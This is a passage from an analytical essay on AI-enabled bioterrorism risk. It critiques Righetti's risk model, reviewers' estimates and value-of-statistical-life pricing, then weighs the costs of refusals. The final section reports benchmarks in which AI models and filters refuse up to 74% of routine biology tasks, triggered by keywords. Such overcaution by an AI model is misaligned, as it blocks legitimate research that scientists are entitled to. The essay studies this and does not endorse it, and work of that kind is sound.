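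With AI, the total rises to 0.069 attacks a year, about one every 15 years, and the probability of an epidemic rises to 1.4%. Righetti reports 1.05%, and using 26% instead of 33% for operational success would lower the 1.4% to 1.1%. His estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The summary of his report on GovAI's website gives different results (a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 10,000 deaths), which seem to come from another version.

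In his estimate, the number of people capable of an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people come from groups that are less likely to try. Biologists account for about 70% of the attacks in the baseline and less than a fifth with AI.

In another scenario, AI or other tools also help discover new viruses. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the central death toll to 10 million, which gives a yearly probability of 1.3% and 52,000 expected deaths.

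### How much of the increase comes from the test?

The trial in Righetti's scenario measures only one number in the table, the laboratory success of STEM graduates. He used his own judgment to change four others. An AI system that could teach graduates would probably help biologists too, so he doubled the biologists' success rate and raised the rate tenfold for people in neither group. He also assumed that more people would try if they thought they would succeed, so he doubled the rate of trying for everyone except biologists. The table below adds these changes in turn.

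| Changes included | Attacks per year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0087 | 0.17% |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates rises to 11% | 0.028 | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success of the other two groups also rises | 0.040 | 0.81% |
| More people also try | 0.069 | 1.4% |

(This is this reference's arithmetic from Righetti's central values.)

The trial result by itself accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half depends on the assumption that AI makes more people try, which no laboratory trial can test. That assumption may well be right, since people prefer plans that might work, and Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate. But three of his model's reviewers considered raising the rate of attempts and decided against it, one because it seemed too speculative.

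The planning test doesn't directly change any number. Righetti kept operational success constant because he expected two effects to cancel. AI would help people plan, but the people who newly succeed in the laboratory with its help would be less able than those who could already succeed without it.

The trial's 10 percentage points also can't be added to the model's 1% without adjustment. The model's rate is for would-be attackers, and Righetti estimates that most of them give up within three months, while volunteers in an organised trial may well keep attending. If the volunteers do, their success rate would be too high for the model. The bias could go the other way if attackers who persist longer than three months gain even more from AI.

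Active Site's trial, which reported after Righetti's model, provides a measured result to use in the model. Even at the top of the trial's confidence interval, a 2.62-fold gain, the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates would rise only from 1% to 2.6%. That would raise the model's total risk by about 37%, compared with roughly 600% in Righetti's scenario. This is only a rough guide to the risk from the 2025 AI models, because the trial's tasks stopped short of making a complete virus and it didn't include trained biologists. Doubling the biologists' success rate alone would raise the baseline risk by about 70%, so a trial with biologists might matter more than another one with novices.

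### From ranges to a single figure

Righetti is uncertain about every input, so he gives each one a range and combines them with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values to get deaths per year, and repeats this 100,000 times. The middle result is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% credible interval. That interval is 146 to 35,000 deaths per year at baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI.

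The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are the medians of these results, although Righetti calls them expected deaths. A cost-benefit analysis needs the mean. Suppose the yearly toll is equally likely to be 100, 2,000 or 30,000 deaths. The median is 2,000, but preventing these deaths would save an average of 10,700 lives a year. When a few possible values are far larger than the rest, the median can be much lower than the mean because it doesn't depend on how large those values are.

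There are two rough ways to see how much this matters. One is to multiply the central values in Righetti's table, and the other is to fit a curve to his published results and calculate its mean. A suitable curve is the log-normal, which looks like an ordinary bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale and has a long upper tail. Its mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie 3.29σ apart on the logarithmic scale, so for the baseline

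σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / 3.29 ≈ 1.67, and exp(σ²/2) ≈ 4.0.

The same calculation with AI gives 4.1.

| Deaths per year | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's median | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Central values multiplied (this reference's arithmetic) | 4,300 | 34,000 | 30,000 |
| Mean of the fitted log-normal (this reference's arithmetic) | 8,000 | 58,000 | 50,000 |

With 26% for operational success, the middle row becomes 4,100 and 28,000, about twice the headline in both cases.

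Multiplying the central values gives a higher result than the simulation, mainly because of the death toll. A log-normal with 90% of its values between 100,000 and 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so Righetti's 2.5 million is close to a mean. Replacing it with 1 million gives 1,700 deaths at baseline and 14,000 with AI, almost exactly his headline result. The product still falls short of the fitted mean because other central values are medians. For example, the central rate at which biologists try is 0.3 per million, with a range from 0.03 to 3, and a log-normal with that range has a mean of 0.8 per million.

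Given the uncertainty Righetti reports, 12,000 is too low a figure for expected deaths, perhaps by a factor of four. But the fitted mean is also fragile, because about half of it comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, where there is the least evidence. The instructions for the reviewers include a similar warning that a log-normal death toll between 100,000 and 10 million averages 2.7 million, but only 1.7 million if it is cut off at 10 million. Reporting the median alongside the mean, and how the mean changes when the worst outcomes are capped, would show a developer how much of a safeguard's value depends on those outcomes.

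### Eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He advised them to spend about five hours in total reading a draft of his reasoning and making their forecasts. They gave a low and a high value for each parameter, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and could give a different final estimate. They then read summaries of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

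| Median estimates | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, with AI | Deaths, baseline | Deaths, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti describes the reviewers' estimates as similar to his, if somewhat lower for some outputs. That is fair for total deaths, given how wide the ranges are, but the estimates differ more on the increase in deaths, which is what matters for a decision about AI. Righetti's estimate rises by 12,000 deaths a year, compared with 6,000 for the reviewers as a whole and about 2,000 for the median expert. The median expert's figures would therefore justify only about a sixth as much spending on safeguards as Righetti's.

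Subtracting one group median from another isn't the same as asking each expert for the increase, and with six people a single answer can shift the result. The experts' ranges are also very wide, from 58 to 237,000 deaths at baseline and from 500 to 550,000 with AI. Fitting log-normals through the experts' medians, with spreads taken from these ranges, would give a lower mean with AI (about 67,000) than without it (about 122,000). Fitting them only to the ends of the ranges would give a higher mean with AI (about 160,000) than without it (about 90,000). All these means combine separate medians from six people, and may not match what any one expert believes. Calculating a sensible mean would require each expert's full distribution.

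The agreement is also weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. The reviewers had all seen Righetti's numbers and reasons first, which tends to pull answers towards them, and he acknowledges this trade-off. FRI had recommended the five superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its 2025 survey, and Righetti also used that survey as a source for several inputs. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that didn't overlap. Five reviewers doubted that operational success was a useful parameter, and one didn't expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems.

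### Guessing how many people would try

The least certain number is how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti's range for biologists spans a factor of 100, and since they account for most of the baseline, the total is almost proportional to their rate. If every group's rate were ten times lower, AI would still multiply the risk by about seven, but the 12,000 extra deaths would become 1,200. A developer weighing deaths against lost research needs the estimate of extra deaths.

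History gives some reason to think the rates are too high. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a study that Righetti cites. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports an estimate that such attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks, and notes that violent groups strongly prefer conventional weapons. Official predictions have also gone beyond the evidence. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress thought it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* points out that the text of the commission's report arguably didn't support this prediction.

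But we would also expect few recorded attacks if people who wanted to attack lacked the ability, and AI might change that. Inglesby and Relman (2015) argue in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately* that the absence of biological weapons use in recent history is not enough reason to dismiss the concern. Public records also miss plots that police quietly stopped or attackers abandoned. They show roughly one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, while some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year.

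The reviewers didn't settle the question either, as four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise and two thought the opposite. Righetti expects this parameter to be harder to improve than the others, though he notes that governments may hold private information that would help.

### Attackers who adapt

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment, the general method behind Righetti's model, for systems such as power plants, where a valve does not choose when to fail. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that using the traditional method for terrorism is unjustified in general, because terrorists gather information and research their options before choosing.

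Suppose that a building has two doors, and the police guard them equally often because they think a thief is equally likely to try either. If the thief has watched the guards and knows when each door is free, he will nearly always get in, and the police's 50% estimate for each door doesn't usefully describe what he will do. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), part of a later exchange with their critic Ezell, Brown and Cox wrote that asking analysts to allow for the attacker's knowledge "may be worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't. Ezell had complained that they were only repackaging limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified, and they replied that he hadn't refuted any of their technical points.

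This objection is less damaging to Righetti's comparison of worlds with and without the AI capability. He averages over millions of unknown people, which doesn't require knowing any one attacker's plan or target. He also allows for one kind of adaptation when he raises the rate at which people try.

The problem is more serious when a developer uses the model to value a safeguard. If a chatbot refuses to help, an attacker may turn to another AI model, a different weapon or a trained accomplice, and the model has no term for any of these. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* suggests that low-tech methods may be especially attractive to bioterrorists, so some of those who gave up on making a virus would still do harm by other means, though usually much less. Even so, counting every death the model attributes to the AI system as one that a filter would prevent overstates what refusing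 achieves.

### Skill, thin evidence and missing actors

Studies of real attackers usually emphasise how much they struggled. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes research on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that failed to make effective biological weapons despite having money and scientific expertise. That research suggested biological weapons require more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones. Scientists outside the field may not appreciate the difficulty. According to *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, interviews with a team that had synthesised a virus showed that repeating the work was hard even for virologists who knew the system.

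Anyone who believes this objection can enter a lower laboratory success rate in Righetti's model, though he already assumes that only 1% of STEM graduates would succeed. Some experts made the opposite case to him, pointing out that many accounts of tacit skill rely on examples from the 1980s and 1990s and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. The model can't settle this disagreement, but Righetti used a sensitivity test to see how much the success rate affects the estimate. Raising it to 10% for STEM graduates and changing nothing else left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Also assuming one attempt per million graduates a year took them above 100,000.

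In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from late 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, and sometimes unclear about its methods. They knew of no empirical study linking the information people get from language models to the later steps of an attack. They also cited estimates, including one by Righetti (2024), that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Righetti's 2025 model has a baseline of 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. That figure depends on the laboratory success rate, for which he rates the evidence as low. Differences in definition may also explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

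Some of this criticism is out of date. Active Site's trial has since tested the laboratory step directly, and AI systems have become far more capable than the ones in the 2024 studies. But neither development shows how many people would try, or how often a release would become an epidemic. Peppin and colleagues recommended analysing the whole chain from information to harm, and Righetti does that, using his own judgments, with ranges, where there were no measurements. His estimate of 12,000 deaths is best read as a result of those judgments, since most of the links in the chain remain unmeasured.

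The model also leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists alleged military use and alleged testing on people by state weapons programmes, as well as attacks by individuals and groups. Righetti left out states and larger groups on purpose, because lone attackers are among the least able today and AI could make the largest difference to them. A state with its own laboratories may gain little from a chatbot.

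His estimate is a lower bound on the total risk only if his numbers for lone attackers are about right. If lone attackers try a tenth as often as he assumes, the true risk from them is a tenth of his estimate, and the risk from everyone he left out might not make up the difference.

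## What happens when deaths are converted into dollars?

Righetti values 12,000 extra deaths a year at roughly $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. The $8.75 million is a value of a statistical life, and most arguments about it start from how economists measure it.

### A price for small risks

Consider two window cleaners with the same employer, hours and skills. One cleans shops at street level, where 2 in 100,000 cleaners die at work each year. The other cleans towers, where 12 in 100,000 die, and earns $1,400 a year more. The tower cleaner accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death in return for $1,400, so

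VSL = $1,400 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14 million.

Put another way, 10,000 tower cleaners together receive an extra $14 million a year, and on average one more of them dies.

Economists compare thousands of jobs to estimate how much pay rises with the risk of death, after allowing for other differences such as education and industry. If pay rises 7 cents an hour for each additional annual death per 100,000 workers, then over a full-time year of 2,000 hours the extra pay comes to $0.07 × 2,000 × 100,000, or $14 million per expected death. Other studies look at what people spend on smoke detectors or car safety options, or ask them directly what they would pay to reduce a risk. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million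 to prevent one expected death.

The value of a statistical life does not put a price on a known person. The tower cleaner would not agree to die tomorrow for $14 million, and if he were trapped on a ledge, nobody would stop the rescue once it had cost that much. The EPA thought the term so misleading that it proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction."

Analysts usually estimate the dollar value of a death from how much money people accept for a higher risk of dying themselves (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2020). People exposed to a human-caused epidemic haven't agreed to the risk, and nobody pays them for it.

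### What US agencies use

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a value per statistical life of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) bases these figures on a literature review whose estimates ran from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013, with a midpoint of $9 million. Inflation and rising real incomes since then add about 55%. HHS assumes the value will keep growing in proportion to real earnings, at about 1.1% a year.

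The Department of Transportation's figure is almost the same. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out a method from 2013, and updates for prices and incomes have raised the value from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. The EPA's standard value is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their study and apply to everyone, regardless of age or income.

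EPA (2024) tells its analysts that the ideal value of a statistical life (VSL) would come from the people a policy affects and the kind of risk it reduces, but that time and money rarely allow this. So analysts apply a number that economists mostly inferred from workplace accidents to air pollution or an epidemic.

Agencies can also decline to price lives at all. The Daily Beast (2026) reported that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its limits on fine particles and ozone would save, but kept counting what the limits cost companies. Krupnick (2026) criticised the change in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Leaving the value of lives out of a dollar calculation has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero.

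### 12,000 deaths at six prices

Righetti took his $8.75 million from the values US agencies were using in 2020, adjusted for inflation, and it is now well below the HHS and DOT figures. His appendix lists four lower values. One is the central result of a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies. Two start from a dollar value for a year of life and assume each victim loses about 30 years. The lowest scales the value of life by income. The table below adds the current HHS value and applies all six to the same 12,000 deaths.

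| Basis of the value | Per death | 12,000 deaths | With economic losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, 2026 | $14.1 million | $169 billion | $176 billion |
| US agencies in 2020, adjusted for inflation (Righetti's choice) | $8.75 million | $105 billion | $112 billion |
| Meta-analysis | $7 million | $84 billion | $91 billion |
| $100,000 per year of life | $3 million | $36 billion | $43 billion |
| Four times average world consumption per year of life | $1.5 million | $18 billion | $25 billion |
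| Scaled by income | $1.3 million | $16 billion | $22 billion |

(The totals are this reference's arithmetic. The last column adds $0.57 million per death, which the next part explains.)

Righetti concludes that his scenario would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. He puts the threshold at $100 billion, which his own estimate exceeds by 5%. Any VSL below about $8.3 million would bring the total under $100 billion, and four of the six are below that. The framework's own threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, reaching it would take a VSL of nearly $17 million, which is higher than any of the six. HHS's high estimate would be enough, giving a total of $258 billion. OpenAI's definition also counts the death of thousands of people as severe harm, so someone could apply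 it to Righetti's scenario without converting deaths into dollars.

Righetti seems to have raised the value he assigns to each death from $3 million to $8.75 million. The heading above his list still reads "$3M per death", and the list marks that value as "Preferred". In one sentence, the text gives $9 trillion as the cost of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which fits $3 million per death plus economic losses, while $8.75 million gives the $23 trillion in his summary table. An earlier draft probably used the lower value, which would reduce the headline estimate of $100 billion to about $40 billion without any change in his view of the danger. He says that lower values are defensible for a worldwide risk, and he reports the deaths separately so that readers can apply their own.

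The highest price in the table is 11 times the lowest. The number of deaths is much more uncertain, and using means instead of medians would alone multiply every total by about four. Better evidence could narrow the range of deaths, though. It would narrow the range of prices less, because much of that range comes from disagreement about whose willingness to pay should count.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) matters only when lives are on one side and money is on the other. If a filter prevented 2,000 expected deaths a year but blocked medical research that would have prevented 1,500, a developer could compare the two numbers directly, and any VSL applied to both would give the same answer.

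### Economic losses

Epidemics also shrink the economy. Righetti uses a published relationship between the death rate in a pandemic and lost output to estimate the loss. About 8.1 million deaths a year go with a loss of 2.1% of world output, and he assumes that a pandemic lasts two years. With 1% of world output at about $1.1 trillion, the loss per death is

2.1 × 2 × $1.1 trillion ÷ 8.14 million ≈ $0.57 million.

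An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would therefore cost about $1.4 trillion, or 1.3% of a year's world output. Adding this to the dollar value of the deaths hardly changes the total if each death is valued at US rates, but increases it by over 40% if each is valued at $1.3 million.

The economic loss per death depends heavily on the size of the epidemic. In one older study that Righetti cites, a pandemic with 1.4 million deaths reduced output by 0.8% in the first year and one with 142 million reduced it by 10.5%, so the economic damage was only about 13 times as large with a hundred times as many deaths. This may be partly because people stay at home and stop travelling even when an outbreak is fairly small. The World Bank, in another of his sources, attributed two-thirds of the loss from a severe pandemic to efforts to avoid infection. Multiplying deaths by $0.57 million therefore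 tends to understate the economic damage from a small but frightening attack.

Losing a dollar also does more harm in a poor country than in a rich one. Righetti's appendix describes an income weighting that corrects for this, which assumes that losing 2% of your income is equally bad at any income. If everyone in the world loses 2%, the weighted and plain totals are equal. If people in the poorer half of the world lose 10% and everyone else loses nothing, the plain total is 0.8% of world output, but the average person loses 5.2% of their income, so the weighted loss is 6.8 times as large. Evidence from past pandemics and projections gave multipliers between 1.1 and 2.1. Righetti chose a crude 1.25 but left it out of his result. Including it would have added less than $2 billion a year to the cost of the 12,000 deaths, because it applies only to the economic losses.

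### Rich and poor lives

Income makes a far bigger difference to the dollar value of deaths. HHS assumes that the value of a statistical life for Americans rises in proportion to their income over time. HHS does not apply this rule across countries, but doing so would value a death in an average high-income country (about $54,500 of output per person) 59 times as highly as one in an average low-income country ($920). Most people find that repugnant as a statement about human worth.

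Economists who defend the lower values for poor countries reply that a VSL measures what people would give up for safety, not what their lives are worth, and that poor people have other urgent uses for their money. At Righetti's price, removing the extra risk is worth about $13 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people. That is 0.02% of income for the average person in a high-income country, but 1.4% for someone on $920 a year. A government that made its poorest citizens buy safety at the American rate could leave them worse off by their own judgment.

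I find this reply convincing when the people who gain the safety also pay for it, but much weaker for AI safeguards. A villager in a low-income country would bear part of the risk of an epidemic, while much of the cost of a strict filter would fall first on AI companies and on laboratories that can afford their products. According to the EPA, a policy passes a cost-benefit test if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do, so the agency wants analysts to look at who gains and who loses as well. A single world price per life, such as the $3 million in Righetti's list, avoids valuing lives differently by country. The developer should then value lives saved by new medicines at the same price, wherever the patients live.

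### Young and old lives

A uniform VSL counts the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old equally. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance on testing how its results would change if the value for people under 18 were doubled to $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that the doubling rested on four survey-based studies, some of them with parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and none about product safety. The doubling also implied that the value of protecting a person halves on their 18th birthday, and the commission worried about appearing to inflate the benefits of rules it already favoured.

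In one 2003 analysis, the EPA valued the lives of people over 65 at less than those of younger people. After a public outcry, agencies stopped applying such discounts.

One alternative is to value years of life. HHS divides its $14.1 million value per death by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, which is 40.7 years, or 23.1 after discounting later years at 3% a year. Each discounted year is therefore worth $611,000. In Righetti's sources, the average loss in past pandemics is about 30 years of life per death, with a range from 15 to 50.

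| Years lost per death | Value per death | 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $7.3 million | $88 billion |
| 30 | $12.0 million | $144 billion |
| 50 | $15.7 million | $189 billion |

(This reference's arithmetic, using HHS's value per year of life and the same 3% rate.)

A virus that mainly killed the old would fall below the $100 billion line, and one that mainly killed children would come close to $200 billion. One reason to use a single value for every death anyway is that nobody knows which age groups a future virus would kill. Another is that the analyst doesn't have to decide whose death matters more. The commission added that it could still give children priority when choosing what to regulate, without assigning their deaths a higher dollar value.

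### People who do not exist yet

Righetti's calculation leaves out human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, looked at that extreme and asked how much it is worth spending to make extinction by biological weapons less likely. They calculated

cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R),

where C is the cost of the protection, N the number of such events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the protection removes. For C they used $250 billion, their estimate for bringing the world's health systems up to a minimum standard and keeping them there for a century. For L they assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise have lived on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, which makes about 10¹⁶ life-years. They assumed that the protection would cut the risk of extinction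 by only 1%, because anyone designing such a weapon would try to get around medical defences.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" uses three methods to estimate the risk of human extinction from biological threats, because good evidence is lacking. The highest estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median answer was a 2% chance of extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100. The other two methods extrapolate from laboratory accidents and from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, and give risks hundreds or thousands of times lower. If $250 billion were spent on reducing the risk, saving a life-year would cost between 13 cents and $5 using the survey's estimate, and between $18 and $1,600 using the others. Spending the same amount against attacks that kill tens of thousands of people would cost at least $250,000 per life-year.

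The result depends almost entirely on L. If an AI capability added a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, the expected deaths among people alive now would be 8,000 a year, fewer than Righetti's 12,000. If we instead count the 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years of the future at $100,000 each, the expected loss would be $1.6 quadrillion a year, roughly 15 times the world's annual output (this reference's arithmetic). With numbers this large, a filter could never be too strict, however much research it blocked.

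The standard way to avoid this is to discount the future, so that a life-year counts for less the later it comes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with rates of 1% and 5% for policymakers who answer mainly to people alive today. Using the survey's risk, saving a life-year then costs between $770 and $52,000, still less than the $100,000 that rich countries often regard as reasonable in health care. Using the two lower risks, it costs between $110,000 and $16 million, which makes ordinary health care better value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie still conclude that a biosecurity budget should favour the worst cases over small attacks. But they call their estimates rough guesses, and recommend paying for better research on the risk before spending large sums based on them.

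Philosophers have long disputed whether to discount future lives. Most of the detailed philosophical work rejects doing so, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, though government analysts do it routinely. To avoid taking a side by accident, a developer could report expected deaths among people alive today and give any estimate of extinction risk separately, as a probability without a dollar value.

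### Dread

Studies find that people will pay more to reduce their risk of cancer than their risk of a fatal accident. The EPA attributes the difference partly to the long illness and partly to dread, and has proposed adding a premium for cancer. People also often pay more for protection that covers others as well as themselves. Both findings suggest that a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from workplace accidents is too low for an epidemic, which would be frightening and would threaten everybody at once.

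With a 100% premium, the 12,000 deaths would be worth $210 billion at Righetti's price, which would pass even the stricter reading of OpenAI's line. This is only an example, because a study of cancer can't establish the size of a premium for engineered epidemics. One argument against any premium is that spending twice as much to prevent a frightening death means preventing fewer deaths in total, and a death from an untreated disease matters just as much. On that view, the calculation should include dread only to the extent that the fear itself does harm, and the $0.57 million of economic losses already includes part of that harm.

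### When the risk is no longer small

The EPA uses its value of a statistical life (VSL) for reductions in the risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Applying the HHS VSL to larger reductions soon gives absurd results.

| Reduction in a person's risk of death | What they would pay at $14.1 million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,410 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $141,000 |
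| 1 in 10 | $1.4 million |

Most people don't have $1.4 million, so they couldn't pay it however much they wanted to live. The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, and that amount can't keep rising in proportion as the risk grows.

This is less damaging to Righetti's estimate than it may seem, because his 12,000 deaths add about 1.5 in a million to the average person's yearly risk, well inside the range where the method works. The method becomes unreliable for outcomes that would kill a large share of humanity, so the question is how much those outcomes contribute to the total.

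In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Nobody has data on disasters far outside experience, and accounting for that ignorance produces a probability distribution with a fat tail, meaning that the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Economists also usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people the less they have, without limit as they approach total ruin. When Weitzman combined the two, the expected value of an extra dollar became infinite, which implied that society should sacrifice almost anything to guard against the worst case.

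To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to put a price on the end of civilisation. This price works like a VSL, measuring the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of catastrophe. But it can't be estimated from wage studies, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number the analyst chooses. With thin tails, an analyst can ignore everything beyond some point and still be nearly right, but Weitzman found no such guarantee with fat tails.

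Biological attacks may have a fat tail of this kind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite work on chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack with ten times the death toll is only about a third as likely. If that pattern held up to some maximum toll, the average number of deaths per fatal attack would be the square root of that maximum. With a maximum of 10 million, the average would be about 3,200 deaths, and with a maximum of 8 billion, about 89,000, or 28 times as many (this reference's arithmetic). We cannot tell from recorded attacks which maximum to use.

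Defenders of ordinary cost-benefit analysis can reasonably reply that the expected loss isn't infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, and by Weitzman's own definition a distribution with an upper limit has a thin tail. A study of natural epidemics that Righetti uses also found that the probability of larger death tolls falls faster above about a million deaths. Weitzman's practical point still holds, because the finite total can vary enormously with the maximum death toll and the dollar value placed on losing everyone. The record of natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to engineered ones. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

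Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows how little a VSL settles about very large risks. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, is concerned with extinction caused by superintelligent AI, not with epidemics. In his simplest model, a planner who acts for everyone can use AI to make consumption grow faster, but every year of use carries a small chance of human extinction. The planner decides when to stop. Using AI for one more year is worthwhile until

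*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing people get from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing that a little more consumption would add. On the right, *g* is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so at some point the growth is no longer worth the risk.

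Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption today. The remaining assumption is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half as much | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
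| a quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| an eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

(This reference's arithmetic from the formula.)

All three planners put the same value on life today, so they would agree about a small safety rule for window cleaners. Yet one would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction, and another would stop after less than three years. Data on how people trade small risks for small amounts of money can't show which planner is right, because the planners disagree only about changes far larger than anyone has experienced.

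Someone defending the VSL could accept all of this and reply that an AI developer choosing a biology filter is not in the planner's position, because the filter changes the average person's risk by about one in a million and income by a few dollars. The three planners agree about changes that small. This seems right to me for epidemics of the size Righetti considers. The argument doesn't help if the capability also adds to the chance of extinction, because the VSL can't put a dollar value on that risk, which may matter most.

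Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. The planner then accepts much more danger, even when the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. AI's contribution to medicine could therefore justify a risk that faster economic growth would not.

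## What is lost when a model refuses legitimate biology?

AI could speed up a great deal of medical research, but a refusal threshold affects only part of that gain. If a model answers 97 of a biologist's 100 questions and she gets the other three answered elsewhere a day later, the refusals delay her by a few days, a small loss compared with the value of AI to her work. A cost-benefit analysis should therefore count only the legitimate work that refusals prevent or delay as the loss from refusing.

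To estimate that loss, a developer needs to know how many legitimate requests its filter blocks, how much an answer is worth to the person who asked, and what people do after a refusal. Suppose that a filter blocks 100,000 legitimate requests a year, and that each answer would have saved the user $200 worth of work:

| What the user does next | Share of users | Loss per request | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
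| Gets the answer from another model | 60% | $20 | $1.2 million |
| Joins a programme that gives verified scientists fewer refusals | 15% | $40 | $0.6 million |
| Asks a colleague | 10% | $100 | $1 million |
| Gives up | 15% | $200 | $3 million |

The total is $5.8 million, compared with $20 million if every blocked request were a complete loss.

The $200 average could hide enormous differences, since most of the blocked requests might be homework questions while one delays a vaccine for months. A refusal can also block more than a single answer, because AI agents now carry out long chains of analysis, and Brkic and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole job. An agent with a 3% chance of refusal at each of 20 steps would fail to finish 46% of the time.

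### How often models refuse

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from BioSecBench-Refusal, a July 2026 benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks, and each of 16 combinations of model and software attempted every task three times. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most, up to 74% of routine tasks and 62% of "red-team" tasks, which conceal a hazard. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of routine tasks than of hazardous ones.

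Most refusals came from filters that screen a request before the model starts work. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. These filters appear to react to words such as "pathogen". The routine tasks contain many such words, while the red-team tasks hide the danger in attached data. Such filters obstruct research and miss many concealed hazards.

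Models would probably refuse ordinary biology far less than 74% of the time, because Wintermute and colleagues looked for published research that sounds dangerous. The figure also deserves caution because the team has ties to American Wetware and to LatchBio, whose platform they used for the tests. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 was a daily frustration.

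SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a much smaller problem. SecureBio asked 52 models 144 harmless questions, some of them close to dangerous subjects. Almost every model answered almost all of them, and the lowest score was 75%. The strictest models lost some points, mostly on the questions close to dangerous subjects.

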